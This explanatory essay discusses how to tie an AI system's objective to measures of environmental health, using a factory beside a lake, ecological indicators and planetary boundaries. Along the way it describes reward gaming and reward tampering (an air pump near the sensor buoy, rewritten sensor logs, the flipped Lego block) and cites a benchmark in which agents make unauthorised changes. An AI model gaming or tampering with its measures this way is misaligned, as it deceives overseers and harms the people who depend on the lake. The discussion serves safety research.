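# Choosing a measure of substrate health for an AI system's objective when the harm is hard to specify

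## The problem: protecting something that cannot be fully described

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can damage its physical and living surroundings while doing exactly what its designer asked. AI safety researchers often trace this damage to the objective, because the designer asked for one thing and left out many others. One proposed remedy is to make the objective depend on a substrate-health proxy, a measurement of how the surroundings are faring, such as the oxygen in a lake or the organic matter in a soil. The designer has to choose this proxy without being able to list everything it should protect.

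Here, "substrate" means the physical and living systems that an AI system acts on and that people, and often the system itself, depend on. A lake and the biosphere are both substrates in this sense, but the chips inside the computer are not. The word comes from the Latin for "that which lies below," according to an essay from Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of technology, and it has other uses in writing about AI. In computing, it usually means the material on which a process runs, such as silicon or neurons. *The Substrate Veto*, a web essay on the physical limits of computation, uses it for both a server farm and the Earth.

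### The factory and the lake

Suppose an AI system runs a factory on the shore of a lake. It controls the furnaces, pumps and valves, draws cooling water from the lake and discharges waste water into it. It receives a numerical reward for every tonne of product. People in the town drink the lake's water and eat its fish, and the factory needs the water to be cool and clean enough for its pumps. Nobody has told the system anything about the lake.

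Reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from reward which actions to take, describes such a case in four terms. The state is the whole situation at one moment, including stocks, temperatures, valve positions and the condition of the lake. An action is something the system can do next, such as opening a valve. The reward is a number the system receives in each state, and the policy is the rule it uses to pick an action. In the formal version given by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an action A in state S leads to the next state S′ with probability T(S′ | S, A), and a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. How much of the world belongs in the state depends on the job. Dirt and furniture may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but Everitt and colleagues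 suggest that for a system that acts in the wider world, the state could be that of the entire universe.

The lake is part of the factory's state whether or not anyone mentioned it in the reward. Suppose one policy makes 1,000 tonnes a week and sends the waste water through a treatment pond, while another bypasses the pond and makes 1,001. The second policy earns a higher reward because no penalty for polluting the lake offsets the extra tonne. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) make the general point that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

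### Why half of the reward is so hard to write

It helps to split the reward in two, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, do. In the simplest version the parts add up:

R(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s)

The task part covers what the system is for, here tonnes of product, and the environment part covers how the system should behave in its surroundings whatever its task. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right because they have thought about what they built the system to do. The environment part has to cover every other possible outcome that somebody would mind.

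A side effect is a change that the system causes but that its task did not require and its stated objective does not mention. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gave the usual toy example on the podcast AXRP, in which a robot takes the direct path across a room and breaks a vase it could have walked around. At the factory, phosphorus that the treatment pond would have caught is a side effect, but the use of cooling water that production requires is not. Lindner and colleagues concentrate on side effects that would remain even if the system found the best possible policy for its reward. Better training does not remove these, because the fault is in the reward the designer wrote.

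The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is an early form of this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules for a reasoning program: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can work out that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Someone has to add that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, the program needs almost M × N extra statements. Describing a factory with 30 controls beside a lake with 400 properties worth recording would take nearly 12,000.

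*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares the designer of an agent, who has to consider everything the agent should not change, to a logician, who has to specify everything an action does not change.

Logicians have more or less solved their version of the problem by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The designer cannot borrow this default, because it is a rule for prediction and the factory really does change the lake. The nearest equivalent is a rule for conduct, which is to leave things as they are unless the task requires otherwise. That rule needs an account of what counts as a change, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor showed why one is hard to give. He called any particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was switched on, so that switching the fridge on or off changed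 a property of an astronomical number of particles. Nobody would measure fridgeons, but someone still has to choose which properties to measure. A count of individual algal cells in the lake changes every minute, while average clarity over a year may hardly change.

### Four gaps in the designer's knowledge

The designer of the factory system may not know which properties of the lake matter, how much each matters, over what period, or compared with what. Answering one of these questions leaves the others open.

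A designer listing what affects a lake's health will think of oxygen, temperature and phosphorus at once, but may miss a solvent that no factory has used near a lake before, or a small crustacean that keeps the algae down. In practice, designers watch what a system does and patch its reward by hand. Krakovna, Orseau and their co-authors object that this is tedious and misses every side effect that nobody foresaw or observed. Patching also takes repeated attempts, and a designer has far fewer of them with a lake than with a video game, which can be restarted after each mistake.

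A designer who knows the right variables must still decide how to weight them. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. Some of the possible reactions produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others produce toxic waste. Since the penalty depends on mass, the system favours whichever reaction combines high output with little waste, even if that waste is toxic. Raising the penalty shuts the plant down before it makes the plant safe. The designer also can't always work out the weights from the physical change alone. On AXRP, Krakovna recounted an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water was ordinary, but they may care a good deal if it was special in some way, and telling the two cases apart requires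 knowing what people value.

Harm may also appear long after the action that caused it. Phosphorus, for example, can settle into the mud of a lake bed and return to the water years later. Many reinforcement-learning systems discount the future by multiplying a reward by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 a week, a loss ten years away counts for about half a percent of the same loss today. A designer who picks that factor to make training run smoothly also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much weight the system gives to the lake's condition in ten years.

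The remaining gap concerns the baseline, the state or course of events with which the system's effects are compared. The lake's level falls in a dry summer whatever the factory does, so the designer must decide whether to compare today's lake with the lake on the day the system started, with a lake that never had a factory, or with the lake as it would be if the system now went idle. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state will resist all change, including natural change and the actions of other people. Formal definitions of harm require a similar choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cautions that in research on side effects the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact and carries no judgement about how well the system performs, so even a lake that was already dying can be a baseline.

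### Proxies, and two ways to spoil them

Despite all these gaps, a designer can still put a number into the reward, such as the dissolved oxygen at a buoy near the factory's outfall. The buoy's reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the lake's health, which nobody can specify in full. It covers one place, one depth and one substance. Everitt and colleagues make a related distinction between the intended reward, which would encourage what the designer wants, and the observed reward, the number the agent receives.

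The buoy's reading and the lake's health may rise and fall together for years as long as nothing acts on the reading in particular, but that record is weaker evidence than it looks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, proposes a much stricter test, under which a proxy is unhackable if an increase in its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true reward. For the buoy, this would mean that no policy open to the factory improves the oxygen reading while the lake gets worse. But the factory could run an air pump beside the buoy and discharge more waste than before. If nobody has ever tried that policy, past correlation is no evidence of what it would do. This is part of the reason for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measured once someone uses it as a target.

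The air pump is a case of gaming, in which real actions improve the proxy without improving what it stands for. The water around the buoy does hold more oxygen, and the reading is correct. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

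Tampering means changing the sensors, the data or the computation so that the proxy reports a false value. The factory system might recalibrate the buoy or overwrite its log without changing the oxygen in the water. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the program that calculates the reward from tampering with the information it receives. Some authors treat tampering as a kind of gaming, but the remedies differ enough to justify separate terms. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda on learning rewards from human feedback, better reward models could in principle solve gaming, though whether they can in practice is an open question. Tampering, however, bypasses or alters the reward model. Similarly, twenty more buoys would make the air pump a poor strategy but would do little against a system that can write to the database storing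 all their readings.

Amodei and colleagues attribute both gaming and side effects to a wrong objective. Side effects arise when the designer leaves something out of the objective, and gaming arises when the designer includes it imperfectly. Adding the buoy to the factory's reward therefore trades some side effects for some gaming, and whether that is an improvement depends on the buoy.

### The side-effect problem since 2016

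*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave the problem its current name and the example of a vase that an AI system might break. The paper notes that a designer can penalise breaking the vase, but a room holds many other things the system could damage, from electrical sockets to the walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. It also suggests that side effects will be bad on average, because the current state of the world partly reflects what people prefer and disruption tends to move it away from that. Much of the later work on general remedies relies on this assumption.

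*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a test that researchers could run. An agent moves around a small grid, as in the puzzle game Sokoban, and a box stands between it and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again, while a longer route leaves it movable. For several years, researchers tested baselines and measures of change mostly in similarly small worlds. Lindner and colleagues reviewed the results and found them promising for some types of side effect, but still saw open problems with the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight of the penalty.

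The concern has since extended to language models that operate software. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trace it from reinforcement learning to these agents and label every tool by its effect. They separate changes that someone can correct later from those that nobody can undo, judging each by its consequences. Sending an e-mail counts as irreversible because the recipient has read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message.

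*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often such agents overstep. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks in e-mail, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program checks the model's actions against that list. Eleven language models, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted every task. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Both figures include 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the model should ask before it acts and any change counts as a violation. Without those tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change falls to 4.1%, which still shows that an agent can meet the user's goal and make changes it shouldn't.

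The benchmark avoids the frame problem by listing which changes are permitted and leaving harm undefined. This works for a calendar program because it changes named fields in named records, which a task's author can go through one by one, but nobody can write such a list for the effects of waste water after it leaves the pipe.

### Four views of what to do

One approach is to measure the health of the substrate directly and tie the objective to the result, as *The Biological Veto* does in a toy model whose loss function includes a term for stress on the biosphere. Another is to penalise any change the factory makes to the lake, so that nobody has to specify the harm. A third is to learn what people want protected by asking them, watching them or, as *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) proposes, inferring it from the state in which the system finds its surroundings. The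 last is to limit what the system can do, for example by capping its output or its control of the valves, without relying on any measure of the lake.

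## Measure the health of the environment and tie the objective to it

The factory bypassed its treatment pond because its reward rose with each tonne of product and did not fall when the lake was damaged. If the reward also falls whenever a direct measurement of the lake's health falls, the system weighs pollution against output, just as it weighs the cost of fuel. A bypass that yields one extra tonne but does enough damage to cancel the reward for two then lowers the total reward.

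The system doesn't need to understand why the environment matters. The factory's controller could keep a lake alive without knowing why people want fish, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without any concept of comfort. The designer also has to anticipate fewer causes of harm than when writing a list of forbidden actions. Oxygen in the lake may fall because of phosphorus, warm water or a solvent that nobody thought to ban, and a single oxygen reading would show the drop in each case. The designer can also reward repair, since restoring a reed bed raises the reading. People who distrust the factory's operator can take their own water samples, which is much easier than inspecting values that a system has learned.

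### Peterlein's "Biological Veto"

Frank Peterlein has published a formula for this idea on his personal website. No journal has reviewed it, and he calls his models toys. The models make the proposal clear, but they aren't evidence that it would work.

*The Biological Veto* starts from the paperclip maximiser, an AI imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Training such a system means lowering a number called the loss, which for the maximiser is

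Loss = −ΔP

where P is the rate of production and ΔP is its increase. Peterlein adds a second term:

Loss = −ΔP + α·F

Here F is the stress on the substrate and α is a fixed penalty weight, which other authors write as λ. The system expands while stress is low. As the biosphere degrades, F climbs until producing more would, on balance, increase the loss. Peterlein expects production to settle there, below its maximum. He compares F to pain and borrows the term "free energy" for it from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, but he calls the borrowing an interpretive move, not settled science.

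Taken literally, the formula fails when the system plans more than one week ahead, because it rewards increases in production but penalizes the level of stress. Take F = P² and α = 0.5. A system that plans one week ahead raises production to P = 1, where the next small increase adds as much penalty as reward, and stays there as Peterlein predicts. For a system that plans all ten weeks together, the weekly increases add up only to final production minus initial production, while the stress of every week counts in full. Its best plan is to leave the factory idle for nine weeks and start it in the tenth. Rewarding production itself, instead of its increase, fixes this.

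A companion page, *The Biological Veto & Planetary Boundaries*, describes a simulation that uses a gate instead of a penalty. Differential equations model several agents that draw utility from one shared substrate, S. Agents without restraint deplete the substrate, and their utility falls to zero. Agents with guidelines comply only partly because they compete with one another, so the substrate still collapses, but later. Peterlein then multiplies each agent's growth by a "coherence score", C(S), which drops steeply to zero as the substrate approaches a critical level, S_crit. With this change, growth stops in time for the substrate to survive.

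These results follow from the model's assumptions. The guidelines fail because compliance in the model is weak, and the gate succeeds because C depends on the true state of the substrate and no agent can bypass the gate. Peterlein says that the model illustrates an intuition and does not prove a general law. Stopping growth also does not necessarily stop damage. A factory that stops expanding at 1,000 tonnes a week still discharges waste from that output, so a gate that protects the lake would have to act on the discharge.

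In *The Mycelial Veto*, Peterlein proposes wiring environmental sensors directly into the system's loss. His earlier designs relied on citizens to approve or reject the system's plans, but he worries that people could approve the destruction of an ecosystem because they cannot perceive what is happening to it. The readings would include heat, soil and groundwater acidity, bird migration tracked by microphone, electrical signals in fungal networks, and counts of ocean microbes. If the soil's pH dropped below its historical baseline, the loss would rise sharply.

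This would penalize only what the sensors record. It would therefore not eliminate externalities, the uncompensated harms that an activity imposes on others, although he claims it would. Under the rule he gives for pH, an industrial plant that made the soil too alkaline would incur no penalty. The microphones would not pick up a pesticide's effects until fewer birds flew past.

### Whether physical limits would do the job anyway

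A stress term would be unnecessary if physics stopped every optimiser before it did serious harm, and *The Substrate Veto* comes close to claiming that it does. The paper starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. It concludes that every computation heats its surroundings and that, because every substrate can carry away only so much heat, even a misaligned superintelligence would stop when its servers melted.

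The principle is sound, but it sets a very loose limit. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so an ideal machine could erase 10²⁰ bits a second on less than a third of a watt. Real chips need far more energy, and their operators run short of power and cooling. But those shortages limit servers, and *The Substrate Veto* itself lists different limits for ecosystems, including the carbon cycle, ocean acidity and the integrity of the biosphere.

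The lake may be harmed before the servers reach their limit. Suppose a data centre draws cooling water from the lake and runs safely until the water reaches 30 °C, but the lake's trout die at 25 °C. The servers would keep running normally after the trout had died. A forest has even less protection, since people cleared much of Europe's woodland with axes and fire, long before waste heat could have limited any machine. A system's own needs protect only the few properties of the substrate that it uses, such as cool intake water, and whether the rest is protected depends on what the designer measures.

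### Penalty, cap and gate compared

How the designer connects the measurement to the objective matters as much as what is measured, as a simple model of the factory shows. Let P be production, b the benefit from each unit and P² the stress on the lake, so that doubling production quadruples the stress. Let the lake's condition be S = 100 − P², where 100 is an untouched lake and 0 a dead one, and suppose the lake cannot recover once S falls below 20.

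With a penalty, the system maximises

bP − λP²

The best production level is P = b/(2λ). At λ = 0.5 and b = 1, production is 1, stress is 1 and the lake is at 99. If the price of the product rises tenfold, so that b = 10, production rises to 10, stress rises to 100 and the lake is dead. The penalty works as written in both cases, because it only sets a rate of exchange between product and lake. To keep stress at 1, the designer would have to raise λ tenfold too, from 0.5 to 5. Peterlein wants α to be hard-coded and non-negotiable, but a fixed weight lets stress grow with the benefit.

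The spike in *The Mycelial Veto* has a similar weakness. Peterlein calls it a veto, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose that the loss jumps by 20 when stress passes 25, which happens at P = 5. Moving from P = 5 to P = 10 gains the system 5b. If b = 1, the gain is 5, and the system stays below the threshold. If b = 10, the gain is 50, so the system accepts the extra loss of 20 and kills the lake.

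Under a cap, the size of the benefit no longer affects how much the system produces. If the system may take any action that keeps stress at or below 25, it produces 5 units and leaves the lake at 75, whether b is 1 or 10. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) favours caps for a whole economy because of the rebound effect, in which a more efficient factory leads people to produce and consume more instead of keeping the savings. In the model, this kind of efficiency gain is a larger b, which leads to more damage when the penalty has a fixed weight. The paper also recommends satisficing, or aiming for enough instead of the maximum.

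Caps have drawbacks too. The reward for one more unit of stress at the cap is b/(2P), which is 0.1 when b = 1 and 1 when b = 10, so the gain from evading the limit grows in proportion to the benefit. The system also has no reason to reduce stress below 25, even if treating the waste further would cost almost nothing. And capping each factory doesn't limit the total stress on the lake. If stresses add up, four factories that all obey the limit will kill it.

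With a multiplicative gate, the system maximises

bP × C(S), where C(S) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − 20)))

The number k sets how steeply the gate closes around the critical level. The factor b multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which option is best. For k = 1 the best production level is about 8.7, which puts stress at 75 and the lake at 25, only 5 points above the level from which it cannot recover. The system lets the lake fall that low because the gate still passes more than 99% of the reward there. Peterlein asks for an abrupt drop, but a steeper gate leads the system to bring the lake closer to the critical level. At k = 5 the lake ends up at about 21.3.

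| Coupling | Lake when b = 1 | Lake when b = 10 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 99 | 0 | Damage grows with the benefit |
| Cap on stress at 25 | 75 | 75 | The gain from evasion grows with the benefit |
| Gate, k = 1, critical level 20 | 25 | 25 | Small errors matter most where the system settles |

Suppose the sensors report the lake as 6 points healthier than it is. The gated system steers for a reading of 25, so the true condition is 19, which is past recovery. The same error under the cap leaves the lake at 69. A designer can make the gate safer by closing it at 60, which would keep the lake at about 64, but whether that margin is enough depends on how accurate the estimate of the critical level is.

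The couplings can also be combined. A cap at 25 with a penalty of λ = 0.5 leaves the lake at 99 when the benefit is low and at 75 when it is high, so the penalty protects the lake in ordinary times and the cap limits the damage when prices rise. For a substrate that people cannot replace, this looks better than any of the couplings alone. It still assumes that somebody can measure stress, which is defined as P² in the model.

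### What the stress term could measure

Ecologists, who have worked on that problem for decades, distinguish indicators of pressure from indicators of state. A pressure indicator measures what people do to the lake, such as the kilograms of phosphorus they discharge each week. A state indicator measures the lake's condition, such as its oxygen, clarity or fish.

A pressure indicator, such as a meter in the factory's pipe, is easier to tie to an objective because it responds at once and isn't affected by the weather or a farm upstream. But the designer has to list each pressure in advance, and the proxy was supposed to make such a list unnecessary. A state indicator picks up causes that nobody listed, but it also penalises the factory for dry summers and other people's fertiliser.

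The state of an environment also has many aspects. In *Operational perspectives for biodiversity indicators*, Hillebrand, Dajka and colleagues (2025) describe how warming alone can change a lake in many ways. Warmer water can make individual organisms smaller, change the size of populations, disrupt the timing between species that depend on each other, replace some species with others, alter how the whole ecosystem functions and even change the size of the lake. Because these changes can happen together or separately, Hillebrand and colleagues argue that any attempt to report changes in biodiversity as a single number must fail. One business task force on nature-related risk counted more than 3,000 metrics for biodiversity.

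**Vigour, organisation and resilience.** The ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed in 1992 to define the health of an ecosystem by these three properties, and the ecologist David Rapport developed the approach with him and others. Vigour is activity, usually measured as the growth of plants and algae. Organisation is the variety of species and of the links between them, and resilience is the capacity to keep working under stress. Costanza's index multiplies them:

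Health = V × O × R

Unlike a list of chemicals, the definition describes a working system. It has an obvious flaw as a target for the factory, since phosphorus feeds algae and so raises vigour. Multiplication makes the index zero when any one property is zero, but otherwise a gain in one property can still offset a loss in another. If vigour doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while resilience halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the index does not change. Resilience is also hard to observe before it fails, since the direct test is to disturb the lake and see whether it recovers.

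**Karr's index of biotic integrity.** James Karr, an American biologist, devised this index in 1981 for streams in the Midwest. Field workers catch the fish at a site and score 12 features of the catch, including the number of species, the share of top predators and the share of fish with tumours or other abnormalities. Each feature gets 5 points if it is close to what is expected in a similar stream with little disturbance, 3 if it differs somewhat and 1 if it differs strongly, so totals run from 12 to 60. Fish live in the water all year, so they are affected by a night-time discharge that a weekly chemical sample would miss.

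The weakness is that adding the scores lets gains in some features offset losses in others. Suppose the top predators disappear and their score falls from 5 to 1, while two other features improve from 3 to 5. The total does not change. A biologist who reads all 12 scores will notice the missing predators, but a system that receives only the total cannot.

**Species richness** is the number of species in a place and the most common measure of biodiversity. *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, Green and colleagues, 2025) found the term in 19,174 policy documents published between 1985 and 2023. People understand it immediately, and field workers can collect the data fairly easily.

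Species richness is a count of the species present, regardless of which species they are or how many individuals each has. A single individual of a new species raises the count, but the count falls only when a species loses its last member. Suppose a lake has 20 species of fish, with 1,000 fish of each. If 90% of each population dies and a few fish from two new species arrive, the lake has lost about 90% of its fish, but its richness has risen from 20 to 22. Fletcher and colleagues think this asymmetry helps to explain why studies of richness often find no local decline where studies of abundance do.

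They also show that species richness can fall when a restoration succeeds. On abandoned farmland in north-east England, where the aim was to restore woodland, fields were left to revert naturally to shrubland for 33 years. Woodland birds increased in both species and number, but total richness fell because farmland birds left. Two more refined measures, an estimate that allows for unseen species and the Shannon diversity index, also moved in the wrong direction. An AI system whose objective included richness would have had a reason to keep farming the land instead of letting woodland return.

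Richness also depends on sampling effort, since people who look longer find more species. Statistical models can correct for species that observers missed, but they estimate rare species by borrowing information from common ones. For that reason, analysts often leave out the rare species, which are the ones conservationists are most concerned about.

**Satellite greenness.** Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light. The usual index compares the two:

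NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Satellites can measure the greenness of every field and forest on Earth every few days, and a factory cannot easily interfere with a satellite. These measurements detect bare ground, drought and clearance well. But a eucalyptus plantation can be as green as the old forest it replaced, an irrigated crop may be greener than the natural grassland beside it, and a green lake surface usually means an algal bloom. Hillebrand and colleagues describe the same problem with forest cover, which can increase without a gain in biodiversity if the new forests are monocultures.

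Each of these indicators is reasonable for the purpose it was designed for. Hillebrand and colleagues separate indicators for diagnosis, which need many dimensions, causal links and a quick response to local change, from indicators for steering policy, which need to be few, simple and stable over the long term. They argue that no single indicator, or even a single framework, can do both jobs. An AI system's objective has to do both, because it must be a single number that still responds to this week's discharge from a particular pipe.

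The designer can set a separate floor for each indicator, such as oxygen, predators or clarity, and forbid the system to push any of them below its floor. A gain in one indicator then can't make up for a loss in another, as it can when the indicators are added up. However, separate floors produce more false alarms. With 20 independent indicators that each give a false alarm in 1% of weeks, at least one will go off in about 18% of weeks. If a factory stops every fifth or sixth week for no reason, its operator will want the floors lowered. Even so, floors suit this use better than a sum, because a false alarm only loses some production, while a total that hides the loss of the predators could mean losing the lake. People can also see from the breached floor which part of the lake is in trouble. Floors don't protect properties that nobody measures, and strong optimisation puts those under particular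 strain.

### The planetary boundaries

The best-known set of separate limits is the planetary boundaries, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009 to define a safe operating space for humanity. Each of the nine boundaries applies to one process that keeps the Earth system stable, and scientists track each process with one or two control variables. For the climate these are the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause. For the biosphere they are the rate at which species die out and the share of natural plant growth that people take.

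The Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* reports that climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities such as synthetic chemicals are in the high-risk zone. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk, while the ozone layer and aerosols (fine particles in the air) are still within safe limits. The scheme uses 13 control variables.

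The planetary boundaries have two strengths as a model for an AI system's objective. They come from published science that anyone can contest, and they set a separate limit for each process, so a recovering ozone layer does not offset a dying ocean. Reducing them to a count of crossed boundaries removes the second strength. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* reports that all seven crossed boundaries are now at their highest recorded levels of transgression. The count was also seven in 2025, so a system with the count in its objective would have registered no change in a year when every crossed boundary got worse, and would have faced no penalty for pushing any of them further.

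Averages over the whole planet hide regional damage in the same way. Aerosols are within the global boundary, but Down To Earth reports that South Asia has exceeded the safe level. The problem is far worse for a single factory, which could kill every fish in its lake without detectably changing any of the 13 variables. The damage to the lake would again have no effect on the system's objective. Planetary variables could serve as limits for an economy or a very large fleet of AI systems, but somebody would have to divide each limit among the users, and the boundaries include no rule for doing so.

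A published figure can improve even when the environment has not. The Arcadia Foundation's summary of *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) put the human share of plant growth at 30%, three times the boundary of 10%. Globaia's site on the boundaries lists 21% for 2026. The drop is not a sign of recovery, since the 2026 assessment reports worsening trends for every crossed boundary. Whatever explains the difference, an objective tied to the published figure would have credited the system with nine percentage points of improvement.

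### The Earth alignment principle

Some researchers want limits of this kind to apply to AI as a whole. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) define Earth alignment as developing and using AI in ways that promote planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind. They set three criteria for strong alignment. First, AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. Second, people everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power should not be concentrated. Third, AI should support social cohesion, trust and reliable information, because societies without them struggle to make long-term decisions.

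The principle asks AI to help with repair as well as avoid harm. It also covers more than the electricity and water that data centres use. Gaffney and colleagues worry more about AI's effects on the rest of the economy, which a meter on the data centre would not measure. For example, AI could make goods so cheap that total emissions rise even as emissions per item fall.

However, the principle offers very little to a designer who needs a value for F. It places AI systems on a spectrum from strong alignment to strong misalignment, but gives no scale, unit or threshold. It also gives no rule for scoring a system that does well on one criterion and badly on another, such as an AI that cuts a country's emissions but concentrates power in one company. Gaffney and colleagues address governments, companies and investors, and propose risk categories in law and mandatory environmental reporting, so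 it would be unfair to judge the principle as a failed objective function. It specifies what F should stand for but not how to measure it. *Environmental alignment for artificial intelligence* (2025), a short paper that cites it, likewise identifies the problem but leaves open which goals an AI system should align to.

### AI systems that have managed living resources

A few research groups have put AI systems in charge of simulated species and fish stocks. Their results show what direct measurement can do when the measurement is good.

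*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Daniele Silvestro and colleagues, 2022) describes CAPTAIN, a system that uses reinforcement learning to decide which areas to protect on a limited budget. It learns in simulated landscapes where species live, spread and die out as human pressure grows. Its designers choose which measure to reward, such as the number of species that survive. CAPTAIN saved significantly more species than choosing areas at random or by species richness. Regular monitoring improved the outcome even when the data were about as inaccurate as surveys by volunteers. This is the most encouraging result for direct measurement, because it suggests that a rough reading can be much better than none. However, CAPTAIN's only task was protection, so its reward involved no trade-off between production and species survival. The factory has a product to sell,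 and it gains from every error that makes the lake look healthier than it is.

Fishing comes closer to the factory's situation, since the system profits from what it takes. Felipe Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, in *Pretty darn good control* (2023), trained a system to set the catch in a simulated fishery with three interacting populations. They rewarded it for the catch and penalized it if a population came close to extinction. They gave it no model of how the populations affect one another, and it did not try to build one. The policy it learned was more profitable and more sustainable than any policy that takes a constant fraction of the stock, the standard approach in fisheries management. That supports the claim that a system can protect a resource without understanding it. The fishery made this easy, because next year's catch depends on this year's fish, so the task already gave the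 system a reason to leave some. The factory's task gives no such reason to protect the lake, because the factory sells nothing that comes out of it.

Language models did much worse in GovSim, a test that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishing scenario, five agents run by a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then discuss the results. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If the lake starts full, the agents can catch 10 tonnes each per month, or 50 tonnes in total, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses. Other scenarios replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river. The main measure is whether the resource lasts 12 months, and even the best model achieved this in fewer than 54% of its runs.

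Those models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what current ones would do. The reason they failed is still instructive. The agents had an exact figure for the fish in the lake, but their instructions did not limit the catch when the stock fell. Piatti and colleagues found that most models could not work out the long-term effect of their own catch on the group, and that agents did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did. This supports coupling the objective to the measure, since a cap of 10 tonnes per agent would have kept the lake full without any of this reasoning.

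The cap is easy to set in GovSim because its lake has one species, a known growth rate and an exact monthly count, which are enough to calculate the safe catch. The designer at the real lake has an oxygen reading from one buoy, perhaps a yearly fish survey, and no agreed figure for how much waste the water can take.

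## Penalise change in general, without naming the harm

An impact penalty is a term subtracted from the reward in proportion to how much the system changes its surroundings. It requires neither a health index nor a safe level. The designer specifies what the factory should produce, and the penalty applies to anything else the system changes, whether or not anybody has thought of the change as a harm.

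The best argument for penalising change in general is that it helps the designer correct mistakes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats writing a reward as a game with many rounds. The designer supplies a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designer sees what went wrong and supplies a better one. A faulty reward does limited damage as long as the lake is still alive when the next round begins. If the first round kills the trout, even a perfect reward in the second cannot bring them back. So the designer can start without knowing which changes are harmful, provided the system avoids changes that nobody could undo.

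The penalty also removes the incentive to manipulate a health index. A system rewarded for oxygen at the buoy can increase its reward by running an air pump there. Under an impact penalty, running the pump counts as another change and lowers the reward.

### The general form

Lindner and colleagues write most of the proposals in one form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, s′)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state, usually the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s and s′ as a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the system will give up to avoid one unit of deviation. Some authors write β or μ for λ.

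The simplest measure of change counts the features of the world that differ from the baseline. It penalises moving a box to a new place as much as wedging it in a corner, although the agent can undo only the first. Another simple measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. This fails when the task requires an irreversible change. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, which brings the penalty to its maximum, so it gets no further penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

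An earlier proposal had a much more powerful system in mind. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggested describing the world by millions or billions of coarse and unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let X be the event that someone turns the AI on, and let V be the list of values that all these variables take. The penalty is the largest difference that X makes to the probability of any such list:

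R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

An AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of the variables, and nobody has to measure them precisely, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. Chance effects, even large ones, hardly change these probabilities. For example, an AI might serve a voter apricots for breakfast and happen to swing a close election, but it could not have predicted that.

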